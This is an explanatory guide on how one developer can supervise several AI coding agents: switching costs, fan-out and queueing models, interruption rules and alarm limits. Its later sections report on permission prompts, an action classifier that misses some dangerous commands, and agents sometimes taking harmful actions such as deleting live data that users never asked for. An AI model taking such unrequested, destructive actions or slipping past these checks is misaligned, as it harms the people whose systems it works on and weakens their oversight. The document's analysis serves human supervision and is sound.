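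### A rule for choosing

Switching costs the supervisor time at three points. She has to leave a note, get into the other task, and later recall the one she left. She should switch if the useful time she would otherwise lose by waiting is longer than those three added together:

W × (1 − u) > note + recall of the other task + recall on return

W is the expected wait in minutes, and u is the value of staying as a fraction of the value of working on something else. u is 0 if she would only watch text scroll past, and 0.5 if she would plan her next instruction and that is worth half as much as other work.

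Suppose the developer expects the invoice agent to run for 12 minutes. Writing the note takes her half a minute, getting into the upgrade session takes 2 minutes, and recalling the invoices afterwards takes 2 more, so switching takes 4.5 minutes in total. If she would otherwise just watch the agent, switching gains her 7.5 minutes. If staying is half as useful as other work, she gains the equivalent of only 1.5 minutes, which is hardly worth the extra strain. Her break-even wait is 4.5 minutes in the first case and 9 in the second. A tool like Sidecar raises u, the usefulness of staying relative to other work, so it makes sense to stay for longer waits.

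W is hard to estimate. Pu and colleagues tried having a language model predict the length of each wait, but its predictions were too inaccurate and tended to be too high. When the developer doesn't know how long a run will take, she can stay for 4.5 minutes, the time she would lose by switching, and then leave. If the agent finishes before then, she loses less time than she would have by switching. If it runs longer, she loses 9 minutes in total, compared with 4.5 if she had left at once. So she loses at most twice as much time as she would have if she had known the length of the run. Staying at first also means she is there if the agent needs an answer early, as the makandra developer's agent did ten seconds in.

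The rule is based only on her own time. If a colleague needs the invoice fix before lunch, she should stay with that session even when leaving it would save her time. The same recall time also limits how many agents she can keep busy.

### Leaving a session and returning to it

Before she leaves, she writes down three things:

- **Goal:** invoices show the right total after a refund.
- **Last decision:** a refund counts in the month of the repayment.
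- **Next check:** does the March report still add up?

She is likely to lose track of the goal first. The last decision matters because 15 of the 16 people Long and colleagues surveyed had trouble reconstructing what their agents had decided. The next check gives her somewhere to start when she returns, so she doesn't have to read from the top.

She should write the note while the session is still on the screen and put it where she can't miss it when she returns, such as in the session's name or at the top of a file beside it. This gives her a cue that is present both when she leaves and when she comes back, as Altmann and Trafton's account requires. The name should be specific, such as "refund totals" rather than "bug fix", which could describe any of her tasks. According to alexriosme, some programmers deliberately leave an error in their code to mark where they stopped. This is a bad idea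 when an agent is working on the same files, because the agent will probably fix the error.

Notes aren't enough on their own. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and DeLine (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. In a later lab experiment, developers who also had an automatic record of their recent activity completed their tasks with twice the success rate of those who had only notes. A session log can provide a similar record of an agent's activity, but it won't show what the supervisor was about to check.

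When she comes back, she reads the note before the agent's latest message, because the message will draw her attention to what the agent is doing now, which may not be what she asked for. Next she finds out whether the agent is working, blocked or finished, and looks at what has changed since she left, starting with the files and any new decisions. If the agent has put refunds back in the month of the sale, the note makes the conflict obvious. She then does the check she wrote down before replying to the agent.

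For the first week, she should also log how long she takes to do something useful after reopening each session. If the average is 5 minutes instead of 2, each switch takes half a minute for the note, 5 minutes to get into the other session and 5 minutes to recall the first, or 10.5 minutes in total. She should then stay in the first session during many of the waits she now fills by switching.

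## Choosing how many agents to run

The developer runs three agents because she happened to have three tickets. Whether she can keep up depends on how long each agent works without her and how long she needs to deal with it when it stops. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers worked out this calculation for one person directing several robots.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagined a robot that a person guides past trees and rocks to a target. After each instruction the robot makes progress for a while, then meets an obstacle or drifts off course. Neglect time is how long it works usefully before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. One robot therefore takes up this fraction of the person's time:

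interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If a robot takes a quarter of somebody's time, that person can run four. So fan-out, the number of robots or agents one person can keep busy, is the same fraction upside down:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

The developer's agents run for 12 minutes on average, and she takes 4 minutes to handle a request, which gives a fan-out of (12 + 4) / 4 = 4 agents. But she spends another 2 minutes recalling the task, and she can't help any other agent in that time. Her interaction time is therefore 6 minutes, and her fan-out is (12 + 6) / 6 = 3 agents.

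Fan-out is very sensitive to interaction time, and people report quite different figures. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, says he needs only "two minutes every now and then" to tell an agent what to do next. Superset's *managing coding agents in parallel*, a post from a company that sells a tool for running agents, describes spending 15 minutes catching up on what an agent did. With 12-minute runs, fan-out would be 7 with two minutes of interaction and 1.8 with 15.

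Also, a developer with a fan-out of 3 has at most two agents working while she answers the third. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that a car keeps moving while the driver steers it, whereas a factory robot stands still while somebody sets it up. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question is like the factory robot, because it waits for her to finish typing.

A high fan-out is not always good, either. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, a developer who switched to a slower AI model could run more agents without getting more done.

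### Testing the formula on robots

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out by holding races with cash prizes. Eight people at a time searched simulated mazes for 10 targets. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and the researchers took the average number in motion as the person's fan-out. The simplest of the three robot types stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off and tried again, and the third planned a route around the obstacles it could see nearby.

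| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% of maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% of maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The same people with the same controls could run several times as many robots when the robots were more capable or the maze was easier. Olsen and Wood calculated interaction time from fan-out. Because the controls were the same, interaction time should have been the same for all three types of robot, and in the harder mazes it nearly was (3.06, 2.77 and 2.88). The formula fitted less well when fan-out was close to 1, because people spent their time steering a single robot and hardly planned.

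Two of the researchers' difficulties apply directly to agents. They first measured neglect time by leaving each robot alone until it got stuck, but the figures were far too high. In practice, people stepped in early, either because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or because they didn't trust it. The developer should therefore take her 12-minute figure from her own log, and count the times she steps in without being asked.

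The other difficulty was running out of useful work. As people found more of the targets, they had fewer robots in motion, even if they could have handled more. Similarly, a developer with only two independent tickets gains nothing from running a third agent.

### Waiting in line, and waiting unnoticed

The basic formula assumes that the person responds the moment a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of delay. A drone may have to queue while the operator deals with another one, or the operator may not realise that it needs anything. Researchers call the second problem a loss of situation awareness. The corrected formula is

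fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting time, it gives the same answer as the original.

Twelve people, mostly with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. They did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Cummings and Mitchell measured how long the drones waited, on average, for each reason:

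| Reason for waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The operator was working on this drone's problem | 81.5 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The operator had not realised the drone needed attention | 263.7 seconds |

Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, someone forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36–67%, depending on which of four scheduling displays people had.

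Operators lost the least capacity with software that armed and fired by itself unless they objected within 30 seconds. They still lost a third of their capacity, even though the drones did most of the work. Another display warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, but people became so absorbed in smoothing out the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the comparison between displays is shaky, but the result is a good reason to be wary of software that keeps offering suggestions.

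The developer can apply the correction to her log from nine to ten o'clock. Four events stopped an agent mid-task. On average, she took about 18 minutes to notice each one, and each took about 6 minutes of her time. With 12-minute runs, she had capacity for 12 / (6 + 18) + 1 = 1.5 agents, but she was running three. She may not need to drop an agent, because most of that waiting would disappear if she noticed events sooner. However, better notifications can't remove the time agents spend in line behind each other, which depends on how many she runs.

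### Why the average misleads

Even if she notices every request immediately, her three agents will make fewer than ten an hour. They would reach ten only if one always stopped just as she finished with another. Sometimes two stop together and one has to wait. At other times all three are working and she has nothing to answer, and she can't save those minutes for later.

A standard model from queueing theory, originally about a mechanic looking after a set of machines, shows how much this matters. It assumes that:

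- the number of agents is fixed, and each starts work again as soon as she has dealt with it;
- she handles one request at a time, and begins the next one immediately;
- the agents' running times and her handling times follow exponential distributions, meaning many short ones and a few very long ones;
- the averages stay the same however many agents she runs.

Let n be the number of agents, w the average run and s the average time she spends on a request. The probability that no agent needs her is

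P₀ = 1 / Σ [n! / (n − k)!] (s/w)ᵏ, summing over k from 0 to n.

The supervisor is busy for the remaining fraction of the time, 1 − P₀, so she handles (1 − P₀)/s requests a minute. Dividing n by that rate gives the average time an agent takes to run, wait and be handled. Subtracting the running time w and the handling time s leaves the average wait.

With three agents and recall time included, s/w is 6/12. The sum is 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 4.75, so P₀, the probability that she is idle, is 0.21. She is busy 79% of the time and handles 7.9 requests an hour. Each agent's cycle lasts 22.8 minutes, including 4.8 minutes waiting in line for her.

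| Agents | Requests an hour, no recall time | Average wait (minutes) | Requests an hour, with recall time | Average wait (minutes) | Her free minutes per hour, with recall time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 13 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 1 |
| 8 | 14.9 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0 |

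She can handle at most 15 requests an hour, or 10 with recall time. Adding agents brings her closer to that limit but mostly lengthens the queue. With recall time, going from three agents to six lets her handle two more requests an hour but nearly quadruples the wait.

The last column matters most to her because she is also trying to write a design document. With three agents, she has 13 free minutes an hour, in gaps that average 4 minutes, and she would spend part of each gap remembering where she was in the document. With two agents, she has 24 free minutes, in gaps that average 6 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, she should run two agents, which keep her busy 60% of the time.

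Someone with no other work could reasonably run four or five agents, as long as nobody needs the results soon. But they would spend more than 54 minutes of every hour answering the agents, which few people could do well for a whole day.

### Where the model goes wrong

Some of the model's assumptions are too pessimistic. If both the runs and the handling times are more regular than it assumes, she could handle between 7.9 and 10 requests an hour with three agents.

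Most of the errors go the other way. Recall time probably rises with the number of agents, because there are more tasks to keep apart and she is away from each one for longer. Olsen and Goodrich thought that getting back into each robot's situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Suppose that with six agents she needs 4 minutes to recall each task instead of 2. Each request then takes her 8 minutes, so she can handle at most 7.5 an hour, which is fewer than she would handle with three agents.

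The model also assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. An agent fixing a vague bug might work for only 3 minutes before needing her, while one doing a routine library upgrade might run for an hour. If each request takes her 6 minutes and she always responds immediately, the bug would take about 67% of her time and the upgrade about 9%. She could handle one bug and two upgrades, which would take about 85% of her time, but two bugs would require more time than she has. Adding up these percentages is more reliable than counting agents.

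Agents can also interfere with each other, which the model doesn't account for. Three agents form three pairs that might edit the same code, and six form fifteen. In *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, Osmani (2026) compares this to having five engineers work in the same file without coordination.

The most serious problem with the model is that it assumes an agent that has worked for an hour takes no longer to deal with than one that stopped after a minute. In reality, a long run usually ends with a lot to check, and every other agent waits while the supervisor checks it.

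### What practitioners report

Developers who write about their own limits mostly put them between three and seven agents. Osmani, a software engineer, was running seven to ten sessions in January 2026, about half of them in the background. By April he put his limit at three or four (*Your parallel Agent limit*, 2026), because three well-reviewed sessions gave him more code he was willing to merge than six half-supervised ones.

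Willison was sceptical of parallel agents at first because he couldn't always keep up with one. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025), he wrote that he could review and merge only one significant change at a time, but could run smaller jobs alongside it. By November 2025, the most agents he had reported running at once was six, all doing the same repetitive upgrade on different projects. By April 2026, he could start four agents on different problems, but was "wiped out for the day" by about 11 in the morning.

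In *AI agent attention shattering*, the developer duymelinck limits himself to four agents at once. He gives them short tasks because those get the best results, and with more than four he felt pressure to keep checking whether they had finished.

The highest figures come from people with something to sell. Superset's staff reliably manage five to seven agents each and, at the time of the post, aimed to reach 100 each by the end of 2026. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Duthu (2026) reports going from a limit of two agents in March to about a dozen in June. He works for Mergify, which sells software for testing and merging finished changes. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, runs ten to fifteen sessions, according to Osmani's January post.

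| Person or team | Agents at once | What set the limit | Product for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osmani | 3–4 | Quality of review | A book on AI-assisted engineering |
| Willison | 4 | Exhaustion | No agent tool |
| duymelinck | 4 | The urge to keep checking | None mentioned |
| Superset | 5–7 | Time to review | A tool for running agents |
| Duthu | About 12 | Colleagues' time to review | A tool for merging changes |

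The companies have a reason to publish their best weeks because they have a product to sell, though that doesn't make the numbers false. The numbers also measure different things. Duthu counts sessions that need nothing from him, and he keeps finished ones at hand until the work is in use, in case someone finds a problem. He says the number that matters is how many sessions need him in the same five minutes, which is almost never more than two.

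Measurements of agents at work give much lower figures. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven technical staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In January 2026, six of them averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents while at least one session was active. The seventh averaged at least 2.32 and had the largest estimated time saving. METR can't tell whether running more agents caused the saving, and warns that some of the extra tasks may have had little value. These averages include hours with only one agent, so they are consistent with people sometimes running four. The inexperienced developers who tested Long and colleagues' dashboard averaged 3.25.

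### Longer runs, and review as the limit

Duthu's limit rose because his agents needed him less often. If the developer's agents ran for 60 minutes between requests instead of 12, and she still needed 6 minutes for each request, her fan-out would rise from 3 to (60 + 6) / 6 = 11. Twelve agents would keep her no busier than two do now if each ran for about an hour and three-quarters between requests.

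But this works only if a longer run takes no longer to deal with. Suppose instead that her 4 minutes of handling are all review, and that review grows in proportion to the run. She then spends a third of a minute checking every minute of an agent's work, plus 2 minutes on recall each time. A 60-minute run needs 20 minutes of review and 2 of recall:

fan-out = 60 / 22 + 1 = 3.7

Her fan-out never reaches 4, however long the runs become. Longer runs reduce recall time, because she returns to each task less often, but they don't reduce review time. They also increase the average wait, which with three agents rises from about 5 minutes to 14, because a quick question can get stuck behind a 20-minute review.

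Reducing the review needed for each minute of work helps far more. If tests and other automatic checks halve it, the same 60-minute runs need 12 minutes of her time, and her fan-out becomes 6. At the reading speeds Long and colleagues cite, someone who read every line could not keep up with even one agent. People who run several must therefore be leaving most of the output unread, relying on tests, or giving their agents work that produces little code.

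Running several agents is easier when their work needs little review. Willison found that agents could answer questions about existing code, or try out an unfamiliar library, without producing anything he had to merge. He also found code much easier to review when he had written the specification himself. But writing specifications takes time too. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might run for a long time by itself, but the instructions could take so long to write that the person would be worse off.

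Superset and Duthu both have other agents check the coding agent's work and send it back until it is good enough to be worth a person's time. Duthu admits that he can't yet prove these agents catch what a careful reviewer would. He cleared about thirty small issues in three weeks, but that figure leaves out the time colleagues spent reviewing the changes, and he concedes that some of the issues may have been low priority for good reason. A team should therefore work out the limit for everybody together, because if four developers each double their agents and review each other's code, all four have twice as much to review.

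Osmani's *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026) recommends setting the number of agents by how many results a person can review properly, which for most people is a "low single digit". This is the right rule when agents mostly return finished work. A developer who has two hours a day for careful review and needs 20 minutes per result can accept six results a day, whether three agents produced them or thirty. Fan-out is a more useful measure when agents often stop to ask questions or request permission.

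### Adding or removing one agent at a time

The calculations give the developer a starting point, and she can adjust from there:

1. **Estimate.** She takes her average run and interaction time from a week of logs, works out her fan-out, and works out separately how many results she can review in a day. She uses the lower limit.
2. **Start low.** Osmani suggests beginning with one agent fewer than feels right. Her fan-out is 3, so she starts with two.
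3. **Keep the number fixed for a week.** A day is too short, because one difficult ticket or an afternoon of meetings can change the result. The tasks should be of roughly the usual difficulty.
4. **Add one agent if there is room.** She should have no results left over from the day before, be busy with agents less than 70% of the time, and have another task that doesn't touch the same code.
5. **Compare accepted work.** After another week, she counts the results that she checked, merged and didn't have to fix later. If the number hasn't risen, or her own work has suffered more than the gain is worth, she goes back.

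To remove an agent, she lets it finish its task and doesn't give it another, since stopping it halfway would leave her with more to sort out. Before removing one, she can try giving each agent a smaller and clearer task, which Osmani has found is often enough. She should also set a limit on unreviewed results, say two, and start nothing new when she reaches it. Code with Andrea, a site for app developers, similarly advises starting only as many tasks as you can comfortably review.

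The week's average can hide a bad afternoon, so she should also cut back as soon as she notices any of these:

- She accepts changes that she would have questioned in the morning. Osmani considers falling confidence in what he accepts a better signal than any rule of thumb.
- She can't say what two or more of the agents are doing.
- She keeps checking on agents that haven't asked for anything.
- Recalling a task takes noticeably longer than it did with fewer agents.
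- She can't find work that she knows an agent did. Willison once lost an entire feature this way, and recovered it only because Claude Code had kept logs of the session.

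## Deciding which events may interrupt

Even with two agents instead of three, the developer would get about six requests an hour. If every request interrupted her work on the design document, she would lose her place every ten minutes, often for something that could have waited until lunch. If none did, she would go back to finding blocked agents by accident. So she has to decide which events are worth an interruption.

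### Delay against interruption

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposed that software should alert a person to new email only if delaying the alert is expected to do more harm than interrupting them.

An interruption costs more at some moments than at others, and software can only guess what the person is doing. The expected cost is therefore an average over the possibilities:

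cost of interruption = Σ p(F) × C(F)

F is something the developer might be doing, p(F) is the probability that she is doing it, and C(F) is the harm an alert would do then. C(F) excludes the time she spends on the request itself, because she has to deal with it sooner or later. Suppose an alert delays her by 5 minutes when she is in the middle of writing an argument and by 1 minute when she is reading email. If she writes three-quarters of the time and reads email the rest, the expected delay is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 minutes.

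In its simplest form, the other side of the comparison is

cost of delay = r × d

where r is the harm done by each minute of waiting and d is the number of minutes an alert would save. People check their email without prompting, so Horvitz and colleagues counted only the time until the next check. If the developer looks at her dashboard every 30 minutes, an event that arises at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average. An alert is then worth 15 × r, and it should interrupt her only if r is more than 4/15, or about 16 seconds of harm per minute of delay. If she looked more often, alerts would be worth less.

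Because r measures how quickly things get worse, bad news is not always urgent. Horvitz and colleagues give the example of an email about a meeting, where further delay usually does less harm once the meeting is over. Similarly, after an agent has deleted a file and stopped, an alert helps only if somebody can still limit the damage.

The form of an alert also affects how disruptive it is. A window that she has to dismiss interrupts her more than one that fades by itself. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes a later system that compared different displays and sounds on each of the user's devices. It put a dollar value on each option, and if even the best one was negative, the message waited. Users could set the cost of interruption with sliders. *Considering Costs of Interruption and Deferral in Routing Interpersonal Communications*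 (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues) reports that about a thousand Microsoft employees used a related system for phone calls. That is good evidence that the idea is practical, but not that the software made good decisions.

### The rule applied to four events

The developer can try the rule on four events:

- The upgrade agent asks permission to change the layout of a test database, which a script can rebuild in a minute.
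- The invoice agent asks which month a refund belongs to.
- A script fails halfway through changing a database that the whole team shares, and four colleagues each lose half their working time until somebody repairs it.
- The agent on the slow tests finishes a report for next week's meeting.

The table gives her estimates of the harm, in minutes of working time. An interruption costs 4 minutes on the same scale.

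| Event | Harm per minute of delay | Harm over 15 minutes | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible permission request | 0.1 | 1.5 | Log |
| Design question | 0.2 | 3 | Hold |
| Error touching shared data | 2 | 30 | Interrupt |
| Routine completion | 0.01 | 0.15 | Digest |

Only the error justifies interrupting her writing. The software should hold the question until she stops writing, but not for the full half-hour. An alert then takes only 1 minute of her time, which is worthwhile if the question would otherwise wait more than 5 minutes. The completion isn't worth an alert even then, but she has to read the report eventually, so it goes into the digest.

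Based on the numbers, the software should also hold the permission request. But she has already marked it as not needing a person, so she can instead allow such commands in advance, log them, and read the log only if something goes wrong.

These figures are guesses, so she should check which decisions would change if they are wrong. If all the harms were three times as large, the error would still interrupt her and the completion would still go into the digest. But leaving the question would now cause 9 minutes of harm, enough to justify an interruption. The harm could easily be that much larger if a colleague were waiting for the invoice fix. A setting such as "questions never interrupt" is therefore too crude, and she should be able to mark a session when somebody is waiting for it.

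### Why agents' urgency labels fail

Agents are bad at labelling their own messages as urgent or not, which would otherwise be the easier approach. The engineer in the study by Wilmers and colleagues made this point with the comparison to a juice box and a cut finger.

Hochstein uses a paper by Klein, Woods and colleagues, on what makes a machine a good team player, to explain the problem. They argued that the machine needs a model of what the people around it believe and do, and must infer their current state and intentions from their behaviour. Hochstein thinks agents lack a good model of the engineer's goals, so they can't judge when to ask for attention.

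The developer's agents have some of the information the rule requires. The invoice agent has a record of what it asked and whether it can continue. But unless she has told it, it has no record that a colleague needs the fix today, or that she is halfway through a difficult paragraph. It also can't compare its request with those from her other sessions, so all three agents could reasonably mark a message "high" at the same time.

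The supervisor should ask agents for facts and use fixed rules to set the priority herself. Useful facts include whether the agent can continue, whether the action is reversible, and whether it affects anything outside the session's files. She can add the deadline when she starts the task.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a harm scale that could help decide which events may interrupt. In a study of real sessions, an AI model graded the harm in each one from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. The model separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A supervisor needs both grades, because deleting a table is alarming only if she didn't ask for it. Agents can get such facts wrong, so ordinary software should check them where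 it can, for example by looking up which database a command will change.

### When most alerts are false

A stalled agent reports nothing, so the developer needs a detector. Suppose hers checks each session every ten minutes for signs of progress. Of these intervals, 2% contain a real stall. The detector catches 90% of the stalls but also fires on 10% of healthy intervals, perhaps because a long test run looks much like a stall. In 1,000 intervals, she would get:

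| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real stall | 18 | 2 |
| Healthy session | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts, about 16%, are real. With three agents and an eight-hour day, she would get about 17 alerts, fewer than three of them real. Healthy intervals are so much more common than stalls that even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the stalls do.

Catching every stall would barely help, since only 17% of the detector's alerts would be real. If it fired on only 1% of healthy intervals and still caught 90% of stalls, 65% of its alerts would be real. The best improvement is therefore to give the detector an estimate of how long each kind of job should take, which experienced developers already use. Waiting for two failed checks in a row would also remove some false alerts, but it would delay every real alert by ten minutes, and a long test run could fail both checks.

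Her interruption rule also determines how accurate an alert must be. An alert's expected benefit is the chance that it is real multiplied by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a stall in the invoice work does 0.2 minutes of harm per minute and would otherwise go unnoticed for 40 minutes, about as long as the one in her log. The alert could save 8 minutes, and an interruption takes 4 minutes of her time, so at least half the alerts must be real. Only 16% of this detector's alerts are, so it should just put a mark on the dashboard. A warning about shared data that is also right 16% of the time should interrupt her if it could prevent 30 minutes of harm, because it would need to be right only 13% of the time.

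This calculation counts 4 minutes for each false alert, however many came before it. In practice, people who get many false alerts start ignoring the real ones.

### Alarm limits in control rooms and on-call work

Industrial plants have struggled for decades to decide which events should interrupt operators. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to *Alarm handling*, a briefing from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, investigators found that operators routinely ignored control room alarms. There were 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 during one incident. Ignored alarms were only one of the findings, so fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosions.

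Two of the best-known guides to alarm systems are EEMUA 191, published by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, a 2009 standard. EEMUA 191 first appeared in 1999, and its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). Its targets, as listed by the control-system maker ABB, include fewer than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation, fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset, and only 5% of alarms at high priority. Both guides give 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. The Australian plant's ordinary load of 13 to 17 an hour was not far above that.

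According to the magazine, these limits rest largely on the experience of the companies that helped write the guides, so they are rough. Many plants don't meet them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covers 37 operator consoles in normal operation. About a third met the target of one alarm every 10 minutes, another quarter had one or two in that time, and the remaining 40% or so had more.

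Google sets far lower limits for on-call software engineers, who respond when a service fails. Google's *Being On-Call* says one incident takes six hours of work on average, including finding the cause and fixing the bugs behind it. An engineer should therefore have at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, and usually none. Google's *On-Call* adds that the company's reliability engineers should spend at least half their time on project work.

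With three agents, the developer handles 7.9 requests an hour. That is between EEMUA's target of six and its maximum of 12, but it would come to 95 requests in 12 hours, when Google's limit is two incidents. The limits differ so much because an incident takes far more work than an alarm. At EEMUA's maximum, an operator has 5 minutes for each alarm. The developer needs 6 minutes per request, so she could not keep up with 12 an hour even if she did nothing else.

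Google's method is more useful to her than its number. If she keeps half of each hour for her own work, she can handle five agent requests in the other half, but two agents already produce six an hour.

The developer's situation differs from a control room operator's in other ways. Watching the plant is the operator's main job, while the developer is trying to write, so the industrial limits probably allow too many interruptions for her. But she can miss more events with less risk. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the chemical engineers' professional body IChemE, defines an alarm as a problem that requires the operator to act, and many agent events don't meet that definition. A missed question usually leaves an agent idle, whereas a missed alarm can lead to an explosion. She is also less likely to be flooded with requests, because three agents that stop and wait for her can have only three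 open at once, while one fault in a plant can set off hundreds of alarms.

### Approving without reading

The clearest evidence of fatigue with agents comes from permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

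Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an artificial environment without knowing what the company was measuring. During each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

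The company compared users with auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews each action instead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Users caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943 and let 110 through.

Anthropic sells the product and wants its agents to run longer without stopping. The testers also had nothing to lose, and a developer may well be more careful with her own code. But to match the classifier, she would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

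The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because the users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to switch off the protection. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything on the machine. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed, which removes the important prompts along with the trivial ones.

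Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August. It has stopped some requests that a busy person might have approved. For example, when an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, auto mode blocked Claude from using a role with full administrative control. But the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

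### Removing requests at source

Two of the five events in the developer's log needed no decision from her. If that share holds over the week and she gets rid of such requests, her agents will run for 20 minutes at a time instead of 12. By the same queueing model, three agents would make 6.2 requests an hour instead of 7.9, and she would have 23 free minutes an hour instead of 13. The agents would also get about 30% more done, since they would spend less time waiting for her.

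She should start with the most frequent causes. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from another maker of control systems, suggests that a plant's ten most frequent alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the total, and that the plant should act if they exceed 20%. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms to about a tenth of their current number.

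The developer can approve safe actions in advance, such as reading the project's files, editing an agent's own branch, running the tests and rebuilding the test database. She should still require agents to ask before doing anything that changes shared data, publishes code, spends money or gives an agent more access. Each rule should name a particular command or folder, because a rule that allows all Python programs lets an agent do nearly anything. A script can handle dropped connections.

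**Settling decisions in the specification.** *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions* (Martinelli, 2026) responds to an essay in which the programmer Adam Tornhill estimated that running five agents is more like juggling 50 tasks than five. Each requirement contains many smaller, unstated decisions, such as what to do with an empty list or a blocked customer. When an agent reaches one, it either asks, which interrupts somebody, or guesses, which leaves the decision hidden in the code.

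Martinelli proposes making most of these decisions before the agent starts. The specification covers the main case, the exceptions and the business rules, with open questions in a separate list. Work begins only after a person approves the specification. In the developer's case, one sentence about which month a refund belongs to would have saved the invoice agent a 10-minute wait. Martinelli sells training in this method and gives no measurements. Tornhill's rule is to keep to one task that needs judgment and check the other agents during breaks. His essay doesn't discuss specifications.

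O'Reilly Radar's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* warns that long specifications fill much of an agent's context window, and that most agents gradually give more weight to the existing code. It recommends describing only the next change, with its limits and the decisions behind it.

The developer doesn't have to think of every question herself. *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, recommends having the agent bring up the choices. She could ask it to read the ticket and the code first, then list whatever it can't settle. Answering ten questions in one sitting would take her 42 minutes, with 2 for recall and 40 for handling. Answering all ten as they arose would take 60 minutes, or 6 each. The list is therefore worthwhile if more than seven of the ten would have come up anyway, even without counting the interruptions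 saved.

**For a minor choice, the agent can write down its assumption and continue.** Suppose she needs 1 minute to check an assumption during review and 15 minutes to fix a wrong one. If the agent is right four times out of five, each assumption takes her 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 minutes on average, less than the 6 minutes a question takes. If it is right only half the time, the average rises to 8.5 minutes and it should have asked.

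Martinelli would object that the agent should ask a person about a gap, never guess. A written assumption is at least visible, but the agent may build an hour of work on it before anybody reads it. The Texas slides suggest a sensible limit, which is that people should approve any behaviour that users of the code will see. So the agent can choose the name of an internal function, but it must ask about the refund month, because that changes the company's monthly reports.

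All three methods remove chances to catch mistakes, though the prompts were catching few. To check that her rules aren't too loose, she can read a random sample of the logged actions each week. But if she checks 60 and finds nothing wrong, as many as 5% of all logged actions could still be bad, so a sample won't protect her against a rare disaster. Backups, test copies of the data, and passwords that don't work on live systems will help more.

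## Choosing the moment to interrupt

The developer wants to hear about the refund question when she stops writing, but she might write for an hour. Bounded deferral limits the wait. The software holds a notification until she is free, but never beyond a maximum delay that she has set:

1. An event arises, such as the invoice agent's question.
2. The software checks whether she is busy. If she is free, it alerts her at once.
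3. If she is busy, it holds the alert and starts a timer.
4. If she becomes free before the timer runs out, it alerts her then.
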